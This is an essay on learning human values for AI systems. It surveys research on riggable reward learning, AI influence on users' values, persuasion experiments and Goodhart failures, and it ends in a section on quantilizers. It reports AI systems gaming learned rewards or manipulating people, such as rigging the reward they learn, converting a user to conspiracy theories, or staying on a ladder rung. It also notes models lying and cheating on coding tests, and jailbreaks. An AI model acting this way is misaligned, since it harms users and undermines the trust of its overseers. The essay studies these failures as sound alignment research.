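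The paper also suggests getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof by assuming that people's errors come from using limited time and computing power sensibly. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. The assumption is normative, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it that way, since they recommend it partly as an attempt to make sense of people as rational.

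A defender of utility functions can accept most of this and make the values part of the function. For example, an action could earn 3 points for being honest and 2 for being kind. The points explain the person's preferences and apply even to actions nobody has seen before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this reply, but give three reasons why it is not enough. The reply assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. It doesn't justify the trade-offs. It also treats values as simple features, although judging whether a research paper is novel, for instance, means comparing it with everything already known in the field.

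The last point is mainly a problem for simple models, since a utility function can include any calculation a computer can do. The first is more serious. One alternative is to give each option a range, such as 4 to 8 for staying and 5 to 7 for leaving. These ranges overlap, so the system can leave the decision to the person, whereas a system that maximises a single number would act on a trade-off the person never made. But an autonomous system can't hand back every such decision, and whatever it does will favour one of the options.

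### Ratings, written principles and thick models

Developers currently shape the values of language models mainly through ratings and written principles, both described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026). With ratings, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, it asked raters to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but combined their judgements into a single reward. With written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a document in plain English.

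Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described, in their own words, what they wanted from AI systems. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request, which a comparison of two answers can't express. The answers averaged 40 words, and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them, so the percentages are rough. The differences in meaning are still a good argument for something like value cards.

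Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise both of the standard methods. Their objection to ratings is one that *The Specification Trap* also raises, that the same choice can express a commitment or outside pressure. Written principles may be nothing more than slogans, because a document in plain English needs no account of what a value is. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which give values a structure that includes the reasons behind them. They compare this structure to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say. It should help a system to do three things:

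- distinguish values from cravings, fads and the effects of manipulation;
- represent norms and commitments that people share;
- apply values to new situations in ways that people can trace back to what they endorsed.

Defenders of preferences have tried to meet the first requirement by correcting for ignorance and bias. But as with Bernheim and Rangel's approach, researchers can't tell from preferences alone what to correct. Edelman and colleagues add that preferences alone don't show researchers what to ask about either. A researcher can't ask about every pair of options, and will only discover that someone values integrity by asking about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure. To choose those cases, the researcher must already know what integrity is.

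Thick models also need outside judgement. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and set aside things like addiction. But Bob the smoker might say that on a cigarette break he attends to moments of calm and the company of friends, and that these are part of living well. That would make an acceptable value card. To reject it, an interviewer would have to judge whether Bob is describing his values or defending his addiction. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, and they give moral graph elicitation as one example.

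Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never defined or described values. 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow. The researchers collected papers that cited four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback, so the high share of preference-based papers is not surprising. They agreed 86% of the time about which papers relied on preferences, but only 53% of the time about which had a thick account of values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences must be aligned with their values.

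Smart and colleagues also dispute a finding that some defenders of utility theory might cite, that the preferences of language models fit a utility function better as the models become more capable. They reply that this is to be expected, because developers trained the models using the assumptions of utility theory. Even if the finding holds up, it concerns the preferences of AI systems and is weak evidence about whether a utility function can describe a person.

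### Whether language models already know

Some writers argued in 2026 that the problem of getting human values into a machine has changed completely. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that programmers who wanted an AI system to promote happiness would have to define happiness in code, and nobody knew how. A language model has learned what the word means from an enormous number of examples, and developers can tell it what they want in English. One defender of this view gives the example of a child who asks where to find the farm their dog went to. The model correctly concluded, without anyone having defined tact for it, that it should tell the child to ask their parents. On this view, inferring human values is largely solved, and the remaining task is to point the system at the right concept and make it act on it reliably.

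The argument is stronger if human values consist largely of language. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that values exist mainly in a web of verbal concepts, formed by culture and personal history and linked to good or bad feelings. Text would then be a very good source of information about them. A reader replied that some people struggle to put their values into words, and saw no reason to favour words over other kinds of concept.

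Researchers at AI companies report progress. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that earlier models lied and cheated on coding tests, but he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, another Anthropic researcher considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a typical human. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models follow their written specifications better, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

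One objection is that knowing about values is different from holding them. *BACH-V* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separates interpreting an abstract value, recognising it in a concrete event, and letting it guide decisions. Users can still "jailbreak" models, using carefully written prompts to make them abandon their usual standards. A critic took this as proof that the models have not internalised any values. The defender who had called the problem solved conceded that "solved" was an overstatement, but replied that even a model that can be jailbroken contains a usable description of human values, which did not exist before.

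That description may not include a standard for people's mistakes. Armstrong argued that a model can predict everything people say about values and biases without having a reason to accept any of it. A language model has also learned how people use the word "mistake", so it can recognize that Harsanyi's patient made one by asking for the wrong medicine. The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof lacked this knowledge. But where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about Allais's lotteries, the model has learned only their disagreement.

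Pointing to the right concept also takes information. In one online discussion, a reader suggested that human values might be complicated but almost entirely deducible from training text, so developers would need to supply only a short pointer to them. A researcher replied that a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, and that someone has to resolve the ambiguity at some stage. The reader answered that some information is much easier to obtain than other information, and that a modern training set contains about 10¹⁵ bits.

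The pointer could be short. If a model contained a million concepts that might be what we mean by "good for this person", 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. But all 20 answers have to be correct, and if each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of that is only 36%. Extra questions would reduce random errors, but they wouldn't help if people consistently gave the wrong answer or didn't know the right one.

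Training a model on examples avoids asking these questions directly, but the examples may fit more than one concept. A response that is kind will also be rated as kind by the user in most conversations, and a developer who trains on ratings rewards the rating. The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests for this kind of confusion. It gives language models preference data in which a deep value, such as a moral principle, is correlated with a superficial feature, and then checks which of the two the models have learned. Developers can run such a test only when they already know which value they meant.

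## Learning values that the system can change

A system that talks to a person while it learns their values can also change those values. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping a dieter satisfied. The assistant could help the dieter turn down cake for months, or it could persuade them to stop worrying about cake. Persuasion is easier, and it would also leave the dieter satisfied. Even without ill will, the assistant has an incentive to change the person's values whenever its actions help determine which values it will be scored on.

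### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Its example is a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, which is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts R_D, which yields a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, but can choose the easier career by asking the mother.

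A history, h, is the full record of the system's actions and observations. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after each history. An environment, μ, is one way the world might be, including what each parent would say.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the reward function, so that the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

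P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

It is unriggable if the system can't change the reward function it expects to learn, on average. That means the sum

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, over all histories h and reward functions R,

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any later point onwards. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

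| The child's belief | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

With the coin tosses, either parent gives the child an even chance of each career, so the child can't make one career more likely by choosing a parent. But if the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.

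Armstrong and colleagues proved four results about these properties:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.
- Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough.
- A system that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another is certain to be better by every reward function it might learn.
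- A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the system to make such a choice.

The child can make this kind of bad choice without any relabelling. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Asking the father would have been better under either reward function.

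An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if it loses. With either rule, the toss is equally likely to make a white victory or a black victory the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the rule.

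### The banker and the doctor on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example on a small grid. The agent starts next to the father, with the mother two squares away on the other side. Money one square north is worth 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 under R_D. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks someone, it gives each reward function half weight.

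They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose correct reward function is always the one the mother would name. The scores below use the mother's answer for both agents.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
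| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The standard agent knows what both parents would say, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears their answers. It calculates that taking the money without asking is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking would leave it with less than 1. An assistant built this way would have a reason not to ask the dieter a question if the answer would reduce its reward.

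### What the remedy assumes

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general way to stop a system from influencing the values it learns. Suppose designers tell a system to maximise whatever reward function they will write on a note in an hour's time. The system can write the note itself. If they instead specify the reward function they *would have* written had they never switched the system on, forging the note doesn't help the system, because a forged note gives no evidence about what they would have written. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

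The designers must choose the imaginary situation, though. On the grid, the mother's answer is correct only because the experimenters chose a default policy of walking to her. If they had chosen walking to the father, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. The counterfactual agent's advantage when the parents disagree therefore comes partly from how the experimenters defined the correct answer.

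The remedy also makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would have to define the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The method serves the values a person would have had without the system, which seems wrong if the system has helped the person think more clearly.

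### Whose values, and when?

In *Pitfalls*, there is at least supposed to be a correct reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose values really do change. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a set of cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how a person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the person, according to the probabilities

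T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In their main example, a system can show Bob (not the smoker) conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob gives doing nothing 10 points per step and the conspiracy content −100. If the system shows him the content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives it 100 points and doing nothing −100. He returns to normal whenever the system stops. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Who judges | Never show the content | Always show it |
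|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They compare eight rules for deciding which reward function should count.

| What the system maximises | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
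|---|---|---|
| Reward by his values at each moment | Converts him | Favours making people easy to please |
| Reward by his final values | Converts him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Reward by his initial values | Leaves him alone | Entrenches whatever he starts with |
| Reward by the values he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve |
| Reward at each moment, with any influence on his values forbidden | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
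| Reward for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Permits quick harms such as clickbait |
| Reward by one set of values that the designers pick | Depends on their pick | They must already know which values are right |
| An outcome no version of him thinks worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think current methods resemble the riskier rules. Recommendation systems count clicks as they happen, so they roughly follow a user's values at each moment. Training on human ratings is closer to using final values, because people judge an answer after it could have influenced what they value.

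Using a person's initial values can keep them from changing, or even lead the system to change them, although it looks safer. Armstrong's synthesis also fixes a person's preferences at one moment. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and win him back if he ever loses interest. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step scores −10 points by his new values.

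Shortening the system's planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. Converting Bob brings no net gain within the first two steps, so a system that plans no further ahead would leave him alone. Clickbait brings an immediate gain but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon is more likely to use it.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. If it does and she exercises, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudge. She then wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it to at the time.

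Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. She scores the nudge −100 when tired and 100 when energetic. Many people would approve of the nudge but not of the conspiracy theories, yet no rule based only on the model can treat the two cases differently. A system that follows the later self's values will nudge Diana and also convert Bob to the conspiracy theories, and one that follows the present self's values will do neither.

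The model may leave out something important, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant to every choice a general-purpose system will face. Diana's case isn't obviously the easy one, either. She may need the rest, and her later gratitude doesn't show that the trainer was right to bother her.

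### How far AI systems move people now

The best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds concerns political opinions, which mix values with beliefs about facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. Persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up with an earlier version of the model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

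Part of this experiment resembles the incentive problem. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and raised one small model from about 6 points to 9. Developers could apply the same method to any measure of satisfaction that would improve if users changed their minds. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

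Persuasion seems much weaker when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

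The hidden arguments had little chance to work, since 40% of the people assigned to them never saw one. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users also rated this chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change opinions by editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a system trained to change people, because Velez and colleagues did not train the chatbot to do this and told it to be restrained.

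Researchers told the models to persuade in both experiments, so neither shows that a system learning someone's values would try to persuade them unprompted. An assistant can also affect the evidence it learns from without arguing for anything. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those with a personalised model came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information about themselves.

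### Holding people still

An assistant can also keep someone's values from changing when they should. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person whose values V adapt to changing circumstances E, and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. At each step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The person's values move a fraction w of the way towards E, but the assistant also pulls them back towards M with strength α.

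If circumstances shift at a steady speed v, and we leave out friends and random exploration, these rules imply that the person eventually trails behind by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 increases this gap to 0.6 because it keeps reinforcing an outdated picture. With λ = 0.5, the assistant updates its picture faster and the gap is 0.2.

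The model shows how lock-in could happen without anyone intending it, though it uses no data from real users. It also assumes that some set of values is best suited to the circumstances, so falling behind counts as a loss by definition. But a person is sometimes right to resist the way society is moving, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim.

### Governing the change

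Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of aiming at a fixed target. Their system would try to increase a person's well-being within five limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
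- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end.
- The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI system or a human tutor.
- The factual beliefs behind those preferences must not become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

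The limit on false beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate and exercise wouldn't do that to Diana's. Having each of them look back at the end doesn't distinguish the cases, because both would approve. But Kanwal and Tran apply the limit on false beliefs only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. A system could slowly talk a generous person into caring only about themselves without lying, and so stay within the limit.

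The proposal still requires the system to learn values. The system is supposed to increase the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe, so it must estimate this from behaviour, feedback and language. Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open how to measure each limit and where to set it, and acknowledge that someone must still make a moral judgement about which changes are improvements.

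### Which changes are legitimate?

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system would need a way to tell the two apart, but the obvious tests seem to require knowing what the person values first. To judge that Diana's change is good for her and Bob's is bad for him, a system must already know which version of each person to trust.

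Some changes are easier to judge. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests giving someone's later answers more weight if they reflect fuller deliberation, and treating the differences as noise if the answers merely fluctuate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets aside cases where people are only discovering what they like, since they may have had a stable preference all along. The hard cases are genuine changes of value, such as when someone gradually becomes, or decides to become, a different kind of person. The new values are no better informed than the old ones, so more information can't settle which the system should serve.

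One reply is to ask people how they are willing to be changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, calls these wishes preference-change preferences. People might accept influence that helps with their own goals but reject manipulation or methods that work without their awareness. A system could then judge how a change came about without deciding which values are right. For example, Diana could tell the trainer on a calm Sunday whether it may nudge her on evenings when she is tired.

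This is an improvement, because people often agree about fair methods even when they disagree about results. But a system has to learn these wishes too, and could influence them like any others. The wishes can also conflict over time. One reader of *The Value Change Problem* imagined someone who signs a legal agreement to restrict their future self, and later objects to it. Both selves are exercising control over their own life, so a rule that respects self-determination doesn't settle whose wishes should win.

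Waiting for complaints doesn't solve the problem either, because the more completely a system changes someone, the less likely they are to object. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of harmful influence in real conversations with language models. Its labelling instructions count a change as value distortion only if there is clear evidence that the AI system caused it, such as a user saying it talked them into a moral position that was never really theirs. This avoids blaming the system for ordinary changes of mind, but it would miss Bob, who is delighted with his new opinions.

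Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another through changes of heart without a theory of which self has authority. A good friend might try to talk Diana into a run but leave her alone if she refuses twice. They hope AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. That is plausible for an assistant with modest influence, whose user can ignore it or ask someone else, but harder to rely on if the assistant is far more persuasive than any friend and scores higher when Diana gives in.

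## What happens when a nearly correct utility function is maximised

Suppose a system learns a person's values without changing them and makes one small mistake. If it only predicts what the person will choose, the mistake does little harm because it spoils few predictions. If it maximises the learned function, it searches for the option with the highest score, and an option may score highest because the function overrates it. A more capable system can search more options, so it is more likely to find an overrated one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that optimising a learned reward takes a system away from the situations in which it learned that reward.

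Suppose someone has ten free hours and cares about music and friends. Their true utility is √x + √y, where x is hours of music and y is hours with friends, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The learner has left out time with friends, so its function is just √x.

| Hours of music | Hours with friends | Learned score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
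| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving one hour from friends to music lowers true utility by only 0.02, so a system that made small changes would seem to work well. Moving the last hour lowers true utility by 0.84 but still raises the learned score, so a system that maximises that score will move that hour too.

Testing the function's predictions might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the data came from people with different amounts of free time who all divided it evenly. The learned score would be exactly half the true utility in every case, so the two would be perfectly correlated. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026) argues that correlation is the wrong test. Optimisation depends on whether improving the measure also improves the target, and in the table it never does.

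### Leaving out one good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that leaving out a single good can do unlimited damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system maximises a function that rises with some of these features and ignores at least one. However low a level of utility we name, the system will eventually push the person's true utility down to that level or below if two conditions hold:

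- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one of the ignored features can fall far enough.

Music and friends don't meet the second condition, because nobody can spend less than zero hours with friends, so utility stops falling at 3.16. But suppose y is savings, which can turn into debt, and true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), still with x + y = 10. An even split is worth −0.01. If the system maximises x and y can't fall below zero, utility drops to −1. If y can fall to −3, utility drops to −20, and at −5 it drops to −148. The extra x offsets almost none of this loss.

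The first condition rules out goods that can fully replace each other. If true utility were x + y, the system could exchange one for the other forever and the total would stay at 10. The damage therefore comes from diminishing returns, or from goods becoming harder to increase as their amount grows. This seems true of most things people value, since hardly anyone would give up their last friend for more music.

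Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. On the way it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a utility of 20, and anyone who evaluated it then would conclude that it was working. But it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a utility of about 14.

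The British persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a real example of a score that leaves out something valuable. The learned score used to choose the chatbots' replies did not include accuracy, which tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive.

The theorem concerns a system that pursues one fixed function, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two alternatives. First, the system could hold every feature outside its function constant, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. But it would need to know what those features are, in which case it could have included them in the function. Second, people could keep replacing the function with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This is certain to help for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people replace the function. If the system might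 waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Repeatedly replacing the function would work in the example of music and friends, because the person would notice when they began to miss their friends. But ambitious value learning aims for a function that doesn't need to be corrected this way.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different problems, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides into four types. The table illustrates them with examples of a system that helps a dieter.

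| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest score is partly due to error | The system picks the meal whose benefits it has most overestimated |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal only within the usual range | Losing weight improves the dieter's health until they are starving |
| Causal | The system changes the measure without affecting the goal | The system adjusts the bathroom scales |
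| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A company designs sweets that the system will rate as healthy |

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure. Suppose the true values of meals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the system's estimates contain random errors that also have a variance of 1. A meal that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2. If the errors have the same variance for every meal, the meal with the highest score is still the best choice, though its true value will probably be lower than its score.

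When some scores have larger errors than others, a system can choose the option with the lower expected value. A familiar meal scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected value is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. A strange new one scores 4 with an error variance of 3, so its expected value is 4 / 4 = 1. A system that takes the higher score will serve the strange meal. Learned functions are usually least accurate far from their data, so choosing by score pushes a system towards unfamiliar options, where extremal failure is also more likely.

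The missing friends are an extremal failure, because √x was a good guide as long as people divided their time evenly. An assistant that talks the dieter out of caring about cake is closer to a causal failure, since it raises satisfaction without serving the values the dieter started with. A remedy for one type of failure may do nothing about the others. For example, more accurate scales would reduce the random error in the dieter's measured weight but wouldn't stop a system from adjusting the scales.

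### Means mistaken for ends

A learned function can also go wrong by including something the person wants only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful system would look for healthier ice cream, but a system that had learned to value vegetables for their own sake would keep serving them.

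This error can become serious, even though vegetables do make Alice healthier. Marklund and colleagues show this with an agent that moves between three states. In the common state, it earns nothing, and each attempt to leave has only a small probability of success. If it succeeds, it reaches a state that is a means to the goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, where it earns a large reward before returning to the common state.

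Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points (100 for the goal minus 1 for the means), or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned function instead gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. A full round then earns 105 / 102 = 1.03 per step under the learned function, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The system therefore stays at the means forever, and the person loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

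Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to. They also show that a standard way of learning from human comparisons produces this confusion. The method assumes that people compare short clips of behaviour only by the rewards within each clip, but people also consider where the behaviour is leading. In the extreme case of single-step clips, a learner with unlimited data will mistake all the reward people anticipate for reward they have already received.

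Something similar happened in a 2018 study of agents that learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that had learned to value these short successes could keep producing them without ever curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

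The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned functions to fit their definition of the confusion only loosely. A company would also notice that its patients never recovered. But people can only rarely reach many of the goals they care about most, such as raising a child or finishing a book, while they can repeat the steps towards them every day.

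### Uncertainty as a remedy

All these systems treat their learned function as correct. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued that much of the danger would disappear if a system properly represented how unsure people are about what they value. In his example, a robot loses 1 point per turn as it crosses a room to reach a flag, with a baby and some vases in the way. If its designers penalise only running over the baby, by 100 points, it will avoid the baby and smash the vases. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. It might estimate that people value about one in six unknown objects, at 10 points each. On a nine-turn route over two such objects, it would then expect to lose 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points, and it would compare this with longer routes that crush fewer objects.

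People also underestimate their own uncertainty. Suppose they tell the robot that one object in twelve matters, then correct this to one in nine and later to one in six, but in hindsight they care about one in three. The robot could infer that each correction was too small and move to one in three by itself.

The example with music and friends shows how much uncertainty can help. If the system assigns probability p to friends mattering as much as music, it maximises √x + p√y, and the best division has y = p²x.

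| Probability that friends matter | Hours of music | Hours with friends | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 25% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At 50%, the system gets 95% of the best possible result. If friends turn out not to matter, it loses little, since eight hours of music are worth 2.83 and ten are worth 3.16. This calculation also supports Armstrong's hope that a rough synthesis of someone's preferences can be safe, because underweighting a good does less harm than leaving it out.

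This works only because of diminishing returns. If true utility were x + y, a system with any doubt about friends would still spend all ten hours on music. Uncertainty is also not enough if the system has no idea how its function might be wrong. Armstrong himself pointed out in *All I know is Goodhart* that if each possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel out and the system maximises its original function. But he maintained in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that ordinary maximisation can work well if the system takes into account everything people know and don't know about their values.

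Shah objects in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that a system with uncertainty still ends up maximising a single function. Once it has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the remaining candidates, which can fail in the same ways. The average in the table is clearly safer than √x, so Armstrong is right that uncertainty can help. But it is safer only because the designers included friends among the possibilities. If every candidate leaves out some third good, the average does too, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to it.

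In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai imagined people being certain that a particular kind of computation is neutral when it is actually terrible. The system would then give the truth a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Armstrong wanted the system's model to include uncertainties that people had not thought of, but acknowledged that this part of his proposal was underdeveloped.

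Dai was also concerned about waste. Suppose a system knows that one good matters and gives each of 99 others a 10% chance of mattering. By the rule in the table, each of the others gets a hundredth as much as the known good, so together they take about half of all resources. If none of them matters, that half is wasted. A system with permanently vague values might also obstruct people trying to clarify their own, because people who succeeded might want to replace it. Armstrong thought a known loss could be acceptable if it prevented a likely disaster.

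Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* whether Bayesian uncertainty solves the problem. One difficulty is that a Bayesian learner is not always calibrated, so things it considers 90% likely may not happen 90% of the time. A reply in the discussion agreed that extra uncertainty reduces the problem but may not remove it, and that the correct function must be among the candidates. *AISC team report*, from a research group at the AI Safety Camp, adds that the actions that look best are usually in areas where designers have little data. There the system must rely on its initial assumptions, which are very hard to specify.

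### Quantilizers

Another remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed systems called quantilizers for tasks where the utility function doesn't capture everything people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

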